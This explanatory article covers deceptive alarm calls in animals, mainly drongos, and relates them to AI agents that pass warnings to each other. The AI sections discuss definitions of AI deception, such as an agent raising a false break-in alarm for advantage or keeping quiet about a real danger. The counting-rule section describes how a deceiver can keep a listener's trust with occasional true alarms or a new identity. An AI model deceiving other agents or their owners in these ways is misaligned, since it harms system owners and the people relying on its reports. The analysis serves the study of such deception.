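# Exploitation of honest warning signals among interacting AI agents

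## What a warning is, and when it pays to believe one

A warning is a signal that danger is near. Many birds and mammals give warnings as alarm calls, and animals that hear them run for cover or climb a tree. AI agents, which are AI systems that act over several steps with some independence, now send each other warnings as text or data. Some warnings are false, and a false one sometimes benefits the caller. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes a case filmed in the Qinling mountains of central China. Several family units of monkeys were eating maize that the researchers had put out on a small flat plot. An adult female outside the plot gave the "chuck" call, which these monkeys use for predators and sudden disturbances. Monkeys from other units scattered, and she went in and ate.

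The monkeys that ran lost some maize, but if there had been a predator, a monkey that stayed might have lost its life. This difference is the reason to heed alarm calls at all, and the female benefited from it. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) reports that many species give deceptive warning calls, "enabled by the high risk of ignoring them". Once the terms are clear, simple algebra shows how often warnings can be false before a sensible listener should stop heeding them.

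### False alarms, errors and deception

A false alarm is any warning a caller gives when there is no danger. Deceptive alarms are a narrower category. Wang and colleagues use three criteria for what biologists call functional deception: the signal belongs to the caller's normal repertoire, the caller gives it out of context so that listeners are likely to misread it, and the listeners' typical response benefits the caller.

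The benefit criterion excludes honest mistakes. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) add it to an older definition, under which deception occurs when a listener responds to a signal as if it meant X and X is not the case. A rooster that calls at a harmless bird overhead also fits the older definition, and Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023) point out in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* that roosters often do this. The added criterion requires that the response benefit the caller, in the biologist's sense of leaving more of its genes in later generations. If the caller gains nothing, Searcy and Nowicki call the false signal an error.

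None of this requires the caller to intend anything. Some researchers reserve "deception" for callers that mean to plant a false belief, but intentions and beliefs are very hard to measure in a monkey. Searcy and Nowicki consider intent largely irrelevant to their own question, because the listener should lose as much by responding, and the caller should gain as much, whether or not the caller means to deceive. That seems right for the listener deciding whether to run, but less obviously right for predicting the caller, since a caller that understood the effect of its call might try it in situations where one calling out of habit would not.

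It is hard to tell whether any single call was deceptive. Wang and colleagues analysed 7,772 calls from 200 feeding sessions. Potential threats set off 221 of them, and fights among the monkeys set off 142. Another 3,494 came within five seconds of an earlier call, so the researchers counted them as replies. They classed the remaining 3,915 as deceptive by elimination. The main evidence for deception is that monkeys gave these calls more often when competition for food was stiffer, at 1.145 per monkey per hour in winter against 0.633 in summer. But Wang and colleagues concede that the chuck may serve as a general alert or distress call when competition is intense, and they did not play recorded calls back to the monkeys to test how listeners interpret them. The figure of 3,915 is therefore probably best read as an upper limit on the number of deceptive calls.

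Reliability, written q, is the share of warnings that are true. Biologists often use the word more loosely. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal reliable, or "honest on average", if it correlates with something the listener benefits from knowing, well enough that the listener does better on average by attending to it than by ignoring it. As Searcy and Nowicki (2019) observe in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, this standard leaves room for some deception. Turner and colleagues use "reliability" for how often the caller is right across all occasions, including those when it correctly stays silent.

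Whether a warning counts as true also depends on the listener, because an honest warning about a danger the listener rarely faces is, in effect, a false alarm. Turner and colleagues cite hornbills that respond to monkeys' alarm calls about crowned eagles, which eat hornbills, but ignore the same monkeys' calls about leopards, which rarely trouble them.

### The belief threshold

Suppose a listener hears a warning and can either take precautions or carry on. Precautions cost c, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real and the listener ignores it, the loss is L. Suppose also that precautions prevent the whole of that loss. Acting then costs c for certain, while ignoring the warning costs L with probability q, or qL on average. Acting is cheaper when qL is greater than c, that is, when

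q > c/L

The ratio c/L is the belief threshold. Weather forecasters have used the same rule since a 1952 paper by Thompson, according to *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021). Nesse (2018) applies it to panic in *The smoke detector principle*. If fleeing from a noise burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 in 100. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, and that these are normal. Strictly, that figure holds only for noises right at the threshold, and an animal that also flees from unmistakable lions will have a smaller share of false alarms.

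If L = 20c, the threshold is 5%, so a listener should act even if almost 95% of warnings are false. If nine in ten are false, a listener that always flees loses c per warning, while one that has learned from false alarms to stay put loses twice as much on average.

The calls from the monkeys' maize plot give a rough idea of how unreliable warnings can be in the wild. Excluding replies and calls provoked by fights, 221 of 4,136 calls were prompted by a potential threat, so q is about 5.3%. (This relies on the researchers' classification, and a potential threat need not have been a predator.) At that level of reliability, running would be worthwhile if ignoring a real danger did about 19 times as much harm as interrupting a meal, which isn't a demanding condition when the danger is death.

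People also respond to warnings that usually turn out to be false. About 70% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, yet when Howard and colleagues surveyed nearly 500 firms in and around Dallas and Fort Worth, 80% described costly protective steps they would take on receiving an ordinary warning. The firms probably had not worked out q, because only 19% would take such steps when the survey gave them an explicit 25% chance of a tornado, and 51% would at a 50% chance. Many more firms would therefore act on an ordinary warning, which is right about 30% of the time, than on a stated probability of similar size. These are answers to a questionnaire, and the firms may act differently when a real warning comes. But they suggest that listeners can trust a warning more than its record justifies, which would make them easier for a dishonest caller to exploit.

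### How many false calls a listener can tolerate

The reliability of warnings depends on the world as well as on the caller. Let π be the frequency of danger, the share of occasions on which it is present. Let h be the rate at which callers call when there is danger, and f the rate at which they call when there is none. True warnings then make up πh of all occasions and false warnings (1 − π)f, so

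q = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

Putting this into the condition q > c/L and solving for f gives the highest rate of false calls at which listening still pays:

f* = [πh/(1 − π)] × (L/c − 1)

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the same inequality, arranged differently, for storm warnings.

Suppose danger is present on 1 occasion in 100, callers never miss it, and L is 20 times c. Then f* is about 0.19. In 1,000 occasions, there are 10 dangers, each with a true call, and 990 safe occasions. A listener breaks even when callers give false alarms on 190 of the safe occasions. The listener then gives up 200c by responding to 200 calls and avoids ten losses of 20c, which also total 200c.

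So callers can give false warnings on 19% of safe occasions, at which point 95% of their warnings are false. These two percentages are easy to confuse because papers use "false alarm rate" for either one. The 70% for tornado warnings is the share of warnings that are false, 1 − q, while Stephenson's false alarm rate is the share of safe occasions that draw a warning, f.

Honest mistakes use up some of the false calls that a listener can tolerate, and deceivers can exploit only the rest. If callers mistakenly raise the alarm on 5% of safe occasions, that accounts for about 50 of the 190 false calls and leaves about 140 for deception. All the callers that a listener can't tell apart share this allowance. Whether they would stop before exhausting it depends on what each of them gains by calling, and a listener that does not know q has to estimate it from experience.

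The allowance shrinks quickly as danger becomes rarer. With danger on 1 occasion in 1,000 and everything else unchanged, f* falls to about 0.019, although the threshold for q is still 5%. If callers also miss half of all dangers, f* halves. It rises to 1 if L is 100 times c and danger is present on 1 occasion in 100. Taking precautions all the time is then justified even without a warning, and no amount of false calling can leave a listener worse off than doing so. Beyond that point, callers help a listener only if it can trust their silence enough to relax its precautions.

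### What the threshold assumes, and the value of checking first

Precautions rarely prevent the whole loss. Howard and colleagues credit Murphy (1976) with extending the weather rule to partial protection. If precautions prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles, from 5% to 10% in the example.

The formulas also assume that the frequency of danger is constant and that each occasion is independent of the last, which Stephenson calls questionable for hazards such as heat waves. They minimise the average loss, but a listener might care more about avoiding a very bad run. In Stephenson's worked example, danger occurs on 1 occasion in 30 and losses are ten times the cost of precautions. The warning system with the lowest average loss gives false alarms on 8% of safe occasions, while the one that best limits extreme losses gives them on 23%. But Turner and colleagues find that where predators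 are very common, prey that run at every call exhaust their energy reserves, and selection can then favour ignoring calls and continuing to feed.

The most important assumption here is that the listener cannot check the warning first. Suppose instead that a check costs k and reveals the truth in time to act. A listener that checks, and takes precautions only if the danger is real, has an average cost of k + qc. This is better than acting at once when k is less than (1 − q)c, and better than ignoring the warning when k is less than q(L − c). With L = 20c and q at the 5% threshold, checking is better than either alternative if it costs less than 95% as much as the precautions.

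An easy check can defeat a false warning. A monkey that glances round, sees no danger and goes on eating leaves no maize for the caller. Easy checks also make unreliable callers more worth listening to. If checking takes a tenth of the effort of taking precautions, it is worth checking warnings that are true only about one time in 190.

A listener may not have time to check a warning before acting on it. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts an example of Nesse's in which an impala hears a sound from behind a bush, too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to be definitely a lion. The impala could go and look, but that might take too long. Suppose checking is free except for the risk of being too late. If one warning in five is true and L = 20c, checking is better on average than fleeing immediately as long as that risk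 is below about 21%. If half of warnings are true, the limit is about 5%. The more honest the callers are, the less risk of delay a listener should accept in order to check, so an occasional dishonest caller is more likely to escape detection.

A listener's own view of its surroundings works in the same way as a check. In Turner and colleagues' model, natural selection favours the strongest responses to other species' calls in animals that are poor at spotting predators themselves. They cite field evidence from New Holland honeyeaters, Australian birds that respond more strongly to alarm calls while feeding at flowers than while perched in the open.

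### AI agents as callers and listeners

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes how companies are starting to run systems in which one AI model uses, checks or acts on another's output with limited human review. In such a system, the caller might be an agent that reads a server's logs and reports a break-in, and the listener might be a second agent with the authority to take the server offline. Here c is the cost of the outage and L is the damage from a break-in that nobody stops.

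The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, but the losses fall on someone else. A monkey that runs loses its own meal, whereas a server outage hurts the server's owner, and the agent takes that into account only as far as its training or instructions make it. Checking may also be much easier for software than for an impala, at least where the second agent can read the logs itself and nobody has tampered with them. But it still takes effort. *Trust Between AI Agents* argues against simply requiring agents to verify each other as much as possible, and lists heavy re-checking after a failure among the drawbacks to watch for.

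Research on deception by AI took its definition from animal signalling. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) adapted Searcy and Nowicki's wording to an AI system that communicates with a human. Like Searcy and Nowicki, they required that the signaller benefit, which separates deception from error. They left out intent because it is hard to ascribe to an AI system. Their one change was to count withholding a signal as possible deception. Searcy and Nowicki had declined to do so because most of the animal contests they study involve no expectation of cooperation, whereas people do want an AI system to cooperate with them. Under the wider definition, an agent that benefits from keeping quiet about a real danger is deceiving, even though it has given no false alarm.

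Kenton and colleagues expected benefit to be easier to establish for AI than for animals, because designers choose the objective that they train a system on and can measure it. They also allow benefit to be judged by the goal that a system appears to pursue outside its training conditions. The two standards can give different results. A false alarm that earned reward in training may not benefit the agent outside training, and it is then unclear whether to call it deception or a bad habit.

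*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, extends the definition to cases where the listener is an AI model. It counts a signal as deceptive if the listener's response benefits or could benefit the sender, the response is reasonable given what the listener now believes, and that belief conflicts with the sender's own. The last condition differs from Searcy and Nowicki's biological definition, which depends on whether the danger was real rather than whether the sender believed it was. If an agent believes a server is safe but reports a break-in to gain some advantage, and there happens to have been one, the report is deceptive under the survey's definition but a true warning under the biologists'. Applying the survey's definition also requires finding out what a model believes, which is awkward for a definition meant to avoid relying on mental states.

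The survey by Chen and colleagues offers practical tests that are easier to apply. They treat a false output as deception if it becomes more likely as it benefits the sender more, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what the listener does in a controlled experiment. Wang and colleagues' winter figures provide evidence for the first test, but they did not run the playback experiments that would have provided evidence for the third.

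## Fork-tailed drongos: stealing food with false alarms

The fork-tailed drongo is a bird of sub-Saharan Africa that mostly catches insects from a perch. In the Kalahari Desert it also follows animals that forage on the ground, including meerkats, sociable weavers (small birds that forage in large flocks) and pied babblers (birds that live in groups of about five and probe the sand for invertebrates). These animals see little with their heads down, so they run for cover when a drongo gives an alarm call. Sometimes there is a predator, but when a forager finds something large, the drongo may give the alarm when no predator is nearby, then fly down and take the food the forager has dropped.

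*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports that drongos steal 23% of their food by weight. About half of all thefts involve a false alarm, according to *The bird that cries hawk*, National Geographic's account of a 2011 study by the zoologist Tom Flower. False alarms therefore probably bring in a tenth of a drongo's food, or a little more. Baigrie's thesis on drongos and weavers, *Mutualism benefits and the evolution of an interspecific sentry call*, reports that drongos get another 10% of their food by catching prey that other animals flush, and that they spend 29% of their foraging time following other species. More than half of that time is with weavers and only 15% with babblers, although most of the experiments on false alarms used babblers.

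According to the same article, drongos give false alarms about three times as often as true ones. If this journalist's figure is right, only about 25% of drongo alarms are true, so drongos are not mostly honest callers. That is still well above the rough 5% for the monkeys at the maize plot.

### Why listeners cannot tell by ear

For the 2011 study, Flower followed 50 drongos with coloured leg rings for eleven months. He compared recordings of their true and false alarms and found no difference between them. He then played both kinds to meerkats and babblers, which were as likely to abandon their food for false alarms as for true ones. They did not abandon it for drongo calls that were not alarms, so they were responding to the alarm and not just to the sound of a drongo.

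A babbler might still judge an alarm by whether it has food itself. Drongos give false alarms when another animal has food worth stealing, so a babbler holding a large grub has more reason to be suspicious than one with nothing. The later babbler playbacks didn't test whether babblers take this into account, because every bird had food when it heard the calls.

Drongos can also steal food by attacking. Flower and Gribble (2012), in *Kleptoparasitism by attacks versus false alarm calls in fork-tailed drongos*, found that false alarms were more common when the food item was small or the victim belonged to a larger species, which is more likely to defend its food. Drongos therefore tend to call when a fight would not be worth it. A University of Cape Town article on this work suggests that they don't give a false alarm at every attempt, even though they can still attack if it fails, because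 overuse would make the alarms stop working. That is possible, but drongos would show much the same pattern if they weren't rationing alarms and called only when an attack didn't seem worth it.

### Mimicry and switching

Drongos use an unusually large variety of alarm calls. Flower and his colleagues recorded 51 types of call in false alarms, of which six were the drongo's own and 45 were imitations of other species' alarms. Individual birds used between 9 and 32 types, averaging 17. Imitations alone made up 42% of false alarms, and another 27% combined imitations with the drongo's own calls.

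In their 2014 paper, Flower and colleagues investigated what drongos gain from this variety. They watched 64 drongos for 847.5 hours and saw 688 attempts at theft. Drongos that could imitate a victim species' alarm used that imitation more often against that species than against others. To test whether imitation helps, they gave food to 20 babblers and played each of them four drongo calls at 20-minute intervals: a territorial call, the drongo's own alarm, an imitation of a starling's alarm and an imitation of a babbler's. They timed how long each babbler stopped handling its food.

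Babblers stopped for longer after either imitation than after the drongo's own alarm. In the National Geographic account of the earlier study, babblers largely ignored false versions of that alarm, but here they still responded to it, stopping for longer than they did after the territorial call. The babbler imitation worked no better than the starling one, so drongos' habit of matching the call to the victim gained them nothing measurable in this test. Flower and colleagues suggest the habit may still be a good rule of thumb for a bird that robs many species.

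A second experiment tested the effect of repetition. Each of 22 babblers heard four sets of three alarms, with 20 minutes between alarms and three days between sets. In two of the sets, all three alarms were of the same type, either the drongo's own or the starling imitation. In the other two, the third alarm changed from one type to the other. Babblers responded for less time by the third alarm if it was the same as the first two, but not if it had changed. This was true even when the change was from the starling imitation to the drongo's own alarm, which is the less effective call when neither has been repeated. Changing the call therefore has an effect separate from any advantage of imitation.

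Wild drongos do change their calls. The researchers saw 42 drongos make repeated attempts on the same target on 151 occasions, and the paper reports that the birds switched calls on 74 ± 6% of these. A 2014 National Geographic article mistakes the percentage for a count and says they switched on 74 occasions, which would be 49%.

That rate is weak evidence on its own, because a bird that picked at random from 17 equally common calls would change type 94% of the time. Stronger evidence is that drongos were more likely to change their call after a failed attempt than after a successful one (P = 0.039, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time). In 60 attempts that followed a failure, drongos were more likely to get the food if they had changed call (P = 0.045). Both results only just meet the usual 5% standard, and the drongos chose when to switch,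 so something else may have differed between the two kinds of attempt. But the babbler playbacks, where the researchers chose the calls, also suggest that changing calls helps.

### Insight into other minds, or learning from feedback

When a false alarm stops working, the drongo switches to another. Some researchers treat this kind of flexible deception as evidence for theory of mind, the ability to represent what another animal knows or believes. On this view, the drongo understands that the babbler no longer believes the starling call and picks one the babbler will believe.

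A much simpler rule would produce the same behaviour. The drongo tends to repeat a call that gets it food and to try another when a call fails. To follow this rule, it needs some memory of its last attempt and the result, but no idea of what the babbler thinks. The rule also predicts Flower and colleagues' finding that drongos are more likely to change calls after a failure. They describe drongos as exploiting feedback from their targets' responses, and caution that similar behaviour in different species need not come from the same mechanism.

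Other species do similar things with no obvious need for insight. Adams (2014), in *Fork-Tailed Drongos (Dicrurus adsimilis) use different types of mimicked alarm calls*, cites work on Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose chicks grow up in other birds' nests. A chick alters its begging call by trial and error until it gets the best response from its foster parents. Flower and colleagues compare the drongo's changing calls to the malaria parasite, which evades the immune system by varying the proteins on its surface. The parasite has no mind, but a drongo appears to react to the result of its last attempt, which the parasite does not do.

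None of this rules out theory of mind in drongos, but finding evidence for it would require a case where the two accounts predict different behaviour. Suppose a starling call has just failed on one group of babblers, and the drongo then meets a second group that did not hear it. A drongo that kept track of what its listeners had heard could use the starling call again, while one that dropped failed calls would change it. This test would not be conclusive, because a drongo might remember separately how each group had responded to the call. On the present evidence, the feedback account is enough. It also explains why drongos change calls quite often after a success, which fits a loose habit of varying calls, strengthened by failure, better than a precise reading of the victim's doubts.

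### What a listener gains and loses

Weavers fly towards drongos, although both weavers and babblers could avoid or at least ignore them. Weavers do this partly because of a second kind of signal, the sentinel call, which a drongo repeats every few seconds from a perch above the foragers. The call indicates that a lookout is present.

*Singing for Your Supper* (Radford, Bell and colleagues, 2010) compared babblers' behaviour in the two minutes before and after a drongo began acting as a sentinel. Once it began, the babblers looked up less, spread out more, ventured further into the open and caught more food. Playing recorded sentinel calls to eight groups had similar effects compared with playing background noise. The effects were generally weaker than those of a babbler sentinel, possibly because babblers trust drongos less or keep an eye on them.

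Baigrie found the same pattern in 12 weaver colonies. According to the statistical model in the thesis, a weaver in the middle of a flock spent about 21% of its time with its bill to the ground when no drongo was present and 23% when one was. It raised its head about 11 times a minute without a drongo and 7 times with one. The difference was much larger in playbacks to flocks with no drongo. Weavers spent 25% of their time feeding during sentinel calls, compared with 10% during a drongo's territorial call and 7% during the song of another bird, the white-browed sparrow-weaver. But weavers that heard no recording and had no drongo spent 21% of their time feeding, so much of the gap seems to come from weavers feeding less during the comparison sounds. The natural difference of two percentage points is probably a safer guide to how much feeding time weavers gain from a drongo.

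Drongos also use sentinel calls to get their victims feeding again. *Interspecific signalling between mutualists* (Baigrie, Thompson and Flower, 2014) reports that drongos gave these calls after weavers had fled from a false alarm, and describes them as an "all clear" signal. In the thesis playbacks, half the flock was back on the ground about 16 seconds after an alarm if sentinel calls followed it, compared with 34 seconds if sparrow-weaver song did. With the drongo's territorial call it took about 26 seconds, which was not reliably different from either. The all clear benefits both species, because the weavers lose less feeding time and the drongo can steal from them again sooner.

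These figures allow a rough account of what a weaver gains and loses:

- **Extra feeding.** Two percentage points is about one more minute of feeding in each hour on the ground. The estimate is loose, and the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to two minutes.
- **Interruptions.** A weaver feeds for only 23% of its time anyway, so 16 seconds in cover costs it about 4 seconds of feeding, and 34 seconds costs it about 8. The extra minute therefore pays for about 16 false alarms an hour with the all clear, or 8 without it.
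- **Actual alarms.** Flower and colleagues played their calls 20 minutes apart to match natural alarm rates, which implies about three an hour. Their count of theft attempts gives a similar figure, if drongos spent 29% of the observed time following other animals.
- **Stolen food.** If all three attempts in an hour succeeded, a weaver in a flock of 50 would lose an item about once in 17 hours.

On these numbers, a weaver gains more food than it loses, even without counting any protection from predators. The net effect is harder to calculate for babblers. In a group of five, the same three thefts an hour would mean each bird lost an item every 100 minutes. Radford and colleagues weighed prey about the size of a babbler's bill at 0.84 grams, so the loss would be less than 0.01 grams a minute. The babblers' catch rose by far more than that after a drongo started calling. But the researchers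 measured this rise over two minutes, in periods they had chosen to be free of alarms, and it may not last for the several hours a day that a drongo spends with a group.

True alarms are probably worth more than the extra food, although nobody has measured how many lives they save. With one alarm in four true, responding is the better policy if ignoring a real predator harms a babbler more than four times as much as responding does. If a babbler that ignored a true alarm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught, it should run as long as its life is worth more than 4,000 dropped meals. Drongos even give alarms for ground predators that seldom threaten drongos, and do so more with babblers than when alone.

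How much a drongo sentinel adds depends on what other lookouts the listener has. Baigrie cites earlier work in which small babbler groups relied on drongos as sentinels, while larger groups shared the duty among themselves. According to All About Birds' *Thieves With Benefits*, drongos target young babblers more than adults, so a drongo that benefits the group may harm its younger, clumsier members. They can hardly leave, because being alone would be more dangerous. Radford and colleagues considered it unsettled whether babblers gain overall, but the case that weavers do is fairly strong.

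### Can a mostly honest caller afford to lie?

The drongo's false alarms seem to work partly because it also gives true ones. If it never did, babblers would have no reason to respond to its own alarm call, and it would have to rely on mimicking the alarms of other species. The false alarms don't have to be rare, because even if three alarms in four are false, a reliability of 25% is probably still well above a babbler's belief threshold. The drongo's sentinel calls are also mostly honest, since they usually do mean that a lookout is present. It gives hundreds of these in an hour of steady calling, compared with a handful of alarms.

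Mimicry lets drongos give more false alarms before listeners stop responding, because a listener that cannot tell an imitation from the real call has to judge them together. Suppose that a quarter of drongos' starling calls are true, and that starlings never lie and give the same call twice as often as drongos do. Out of every 12 calls, all 8 from starlings are true, and 1 of the 4 from drongos is true. The call is then 75% reliable, even though only 25% of the drongos' imitations are true. The starlings' honesty makes the drongos' false alarms more believable, and the drongos do nothing to maintain that honesty. This may be why babblers responded more strongly to the starling imitation than to the drongo's own alarm. Flower and colleagues also suggest that starlings may be reliable callers.

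A babbler that could recognise a drongo's imitation still could not safely ignore it. Adams found that drongos also imitate other species' alarms when there is a real predator, and tend to match the alarm to the threat, using hawk alarms for birds of prey and mobbing calls for predators on the ground.

Switching then spreads the remaining false alarms over many calls, so that victims don't quickly stop responding to any one of them. But weavers in Baigrie's playbacks were less likely to flee from a drongo alarm the second and third times they were tested, and Flower and colleagues expect that victims might eventually become used to a drongo's whole repertoire. Switching also works only on a listener that keeps a separate record for each type of call. A listener that recognised the individual drongo could count all of its false alarms together, whatever calls it used. Babblers may get little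 chance to learn to do this, since Radford and colleagues report that drongos were with them for only about 12% of the observation time. Animals that live permanently with the same few callers have a much better chance of learning it.

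## Vervet monkeys, ground squirrels, marmots and magpies: learning which callers to ignore

Vervet monkeys, ground squirrels, marmots and magpies hear the same neighbours every day, so they can learn which ones give false alarms. Researchers have tested this in all four by recording one animal's alarm call and playing it repeatedly from a speaker when there is no danger, so that the animal seems unreliable. The recorded animal hasn't actually called and gains nothing, so the experiments test how listeners learn but not how deceivers behave.

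The method relies on habituation, an animal's tendency to respond less and less to a repeated sound. Researchers repeat a sound until the listener stops responding, then play a new one (Carlson, Kelly and Couzin, 2020, *Individual vocal recognition across taxa*). If the listener responds again, it must have noticed a difference. If it doesn't, researchers usually infer that it heard no difference, but the vervets show that this inference isn't always safe.

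### Vervets: which calls lose their force

Vervets are African monkeys with different alarm calls for different predators. A leopard alarm sends them up trees, while an eagle alarm makes them look up or run into bushes. In *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, Cheney and Seyfarth (1996) describe an experiment they published in 1988, which tested whether a monkey that learns to distrust one of a caller's alarms also distrusts the caller's other alarms. They repeatedly played one monkey's leopard alarm to a listener when no leopard was nearby, and she soon stopped responding. When they then played the same monkey's eagle alarm, she reacted as strongly as if there were an eagle.

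The result was different for the "wrr" and the "chutter", two calls that vervets give when a neighbouring group intrudes. The wrr is a long, loud trill, and the chutter sounds quite unlike it. A listener that had stopped responding to one monkey's wrrs responded just as weakly to that monkey's chutters. Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that vervets compare calls by what they refer to, not only by how they sound.

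The philosopher Colin Allen, who helped plan the experiment, is willing to treat that conclusion as controversial. *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys* (Allen, 2013) considers the objection that wrrs and chutters occur in similar situations, so a monkey might simply have learned to associate them. Allen thinks it should be beyond dispute that vervets notice who is calling, because the distrust carried over only to calls from the same monkey.

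A vervet therefore seems to keep a separate record for each caller and each kind of danger. This makes sense if false alarms are honest mistakes, since a monkey that is bad at spotting leopards may be good at spotting eagles, but less sense if the caller is deceptive, because its false leopard alarms are a reason to doubt its eagle alarms too. Once others ignored its leopard alarms, a deceptive vervet could switch to eagle alarms, much as drongos switch calls, but it would gain nothing by switching from wrrs to chutters.

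The carry-over to chutters is a little surprising if the stakes affect which calls monkeys ignore. About 45% of encounters between groups involve only wrrs, whereas chutters accompany chases and fights. Ignoring a true chutter is probably worse than ignoring a true wrr, so a monkey that had stopped responding to wrrs might still have had reason to heed chutters.

Not every species that can tell callers apart uses this ability when it hears an alarm. According to Allen, researchers tried a version of the vervet experiment on meerkats in 2007 and found no carry-over from one call to another. Yet meerkats do recognize each other's voices. Allen and two colleagues later played two contact calls from the same animal about four seconds apart, from speakers on opposite sides of the listener. No meerkat could have moved between the speakers that fast, and listeners became more vigilant than when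 the two calls came from different animals.

The belief threshold suggests why meerkats might not distinguish reliable callers from unreliable ones. If running is the better choice whenever more than 5% of alarms are true, a listener should run whether a caller is right 90% of the time or 20%, so telling the two apart would not change its response. Pollard (2011), in *Making the most of alarm signals*, noted that nobody yet knew when recognising individual alarm callers would benefit the listener. By this argument, it would help if some callers fell below the threshold, or if the listener had an option between running and ignoring the call, such as looking around.

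### Ground squirrels and magpies: giving up on a caller

Richardson's ground squirrels share a network of burrows and call when they see a badger or coyote. James Hare of the University of Manitoba found by accident that tossing his hat towards a young squirrel could make it call, and he recorded calls prompted this way. Milius's *When ground squirrels cry badger* reports that Hare and Brent Atkins played one squirrel's calls while wheeling a stuffed badger towards the colony, and another squirrel's calls with no badger.

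By the tenth false alarm, listeners were no longer as vigilant as they would be towards a real threat. They still responded intensely to the other squirrel's calls, even when the researchers left the badger out. The listeners had heard both callers repeatedly, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. It is also unlikely that one caller sounded more frightened, if a hat had prompted both sets of calls.

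Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019), in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, ran a similar test on Western Australian magpies, songbirds that feed on the ground and live in groups of 3 to 15 adults. In each of eight groups, they recorded two adults of the same sex and rank and chose a third adult as the listener. They played the listener eight calls from one groupmate, 30 seconds apart, and tugged a rubber snake on a fishing line at each call. They also played it eight calls from the other groupmate while the snake was hidden. The two series were played in random order, at least 20 minutes apart.

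After the first call, listening magpies spent 72% of the next 30 seconds on the lookout if the snake was visible and 59% if it was not. The researchers did not count this as a real difference. After the eighth call, the figures were 56% and 9%. The magpies had spent about 12% of their time on the lookout before either series began, so by the eighth call, a call without a snake had no visible effect.

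The 56% may reflect the sight of the snake more than trust in the caller. Better evidence comes from a test ten minutes after both series, when each listener heard one call from each of the two groupmates and saw no snake. Listeners spent longer on the lookout after the call from the groupmate previously paired with the snake, though they did not completely ignore the other caller. The difference was fairly clear over the first 30 seconds (P = 0.013) and weaker over a full minute (P = 0.046).

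Silvestri and colleagues do not claim that the magpies were judging individual callers. They used only one recording of each bird and played it from the direction where the listener could see that bird. A magpie might have learned that one particular sound, or any call from one direction, meant nothing. Playing a new recording of the same bird from a different direction would help separate these possibilities.

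### Marmots: looking around for longer

Yellow-bellied marmots, which are large, burrowing relatives of ground squirrels, reacted differently. In *Nonlinear phenomena in marmot alarm calls*, Blumstein (2025) reviews an experiment he and colleagues published in 2004. They taught marmots to distinguish a reliable caller, whose calls came with a stuffed badger, from an unreliable one, whose calls came with no predator. In their standard playback set-up, the researchers put a handful of horse feed within a metre of a burrow, waited for a marmot to start eating, and played a call from a hidden speaker.

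Marmots fed more after hearing the reliable caller than after hearing the unreliable one. Blumstein calls this "somewhat unexpected", because other ground-dwelling squirrels and some primates feed less, or look around more, after a reliable caller's alarm. The marmots did not learn to ignore the unreliable caller.

Blumstein's explanation is that unreliable information leaves a marmot uncertain, so it checks for danger itself. In a related test, marmots stopped feeding for longer when researchers degraded a call to make it sound distant. A distant caller might be warning of a predator near itself, near the listener or far from both. This result fits the explanation, although it concerns uncertainty about the predator's location rather than the caller's reliability.

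The earlier arithmetic on checking allows for both reactions to an unreliable caller. If L is 20 times c and looking around is a tenth as burdensome as taking precautions, a listener should take precautions at once only when more than 90% of a caller's alarms are true, and ignore the caller only when fewer than about one in 190 are. In between, it should look around first.

This doesn't explain why marmots kept feeding after a reliable caller's alarm instead of going underground. Perhaps a marmot with a burrow a metre away can rely on a caller it trusts to keep watch, as babblers do with a drongo sentinel. Marmots call faster as danger grows and more slowly as it passes, so a listener could use a reliable caller's rate of calling to judge when it is safe to eat. Blumstein does not report a test of this idea.

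### A counting rule for trust

A simple rule shows how a listener could learn a caller's reliability. It counts the caller's true alarms, a, and its false ones, b, and estimates q as

a/(a + b)

In Bayesian statistics, this is the average of a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. The starting counts represent what the listener believed beforehand and need not come from alarms it has heard.

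Suppose a listener starts with 9 true alarms and 1 false one, so its estimate is 90%. The caller then gives nothing but false alarms. If the belief threshold is 50%, eight of them bring the estimate down to 9/18, exactly the threshold, and the listener stops responding after the ninth. If the threshold is 5%, the estimate reaches 9/180 after 170 false alarms, and the listener stops after 171. In general, the number of false alarms in a row that brings the estimate down to the threshold is

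a(L/c − 1) − b

High stakes therefore slow the loss of trust. When L is 20 times c, each true alarm on a caller's record offsets 19 false ones, compared with only one when L is twice c. A deceiver can exploit this by giving an occasional true alarm. It loses little by doing so, and the listener keeps responding to many false ones.

The record is only useful if the listener assigns each false alarm to the right caller. A caller can reset its record to 9 and 1 by taking a new name or by switching to a call that the listener tracks separately. Resetting helps a deceiver most when the listener loses trust quickly. With a threshold of 50%, the deceiver needs a new identity after about nine false alarms, but with a threshold of 5% it can use the same one for 171.

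Listeners can limit the damage by trusting newcomers less. If a listener with a 5% threshold starts each newcomer with a record of 1 true alarm and 1 false alarm, it gives up on the newcomer after 19 false alarms instead of 171. But this also hurts honest newcomers, because each early mistake counts for more.

A listener that doesn't know a caller's record might still learn something from the sound of the call. Blumstein suggests that marmots could judge reliability partly by how noisy a call is. Marmots fed less after hearing a call with 10 milliseconds of noise inserted than after the original call, and inserting the same length of silence had no such effect. But it isn't clear what the noise indicates. Marmots with an intestinal parasite gave noisier calls, while those with higher stress hormone levels gave less noisy ones.

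### Why the animals gave up so quickly

The magpies stopped responding by the eighth false alarm and the squirrels by the tenth. The counting rule gives nine for a threshold of 50%, but this close match isn't evidence for the rule, because the starting counts of 9 and 1 were chosen only for illustration.

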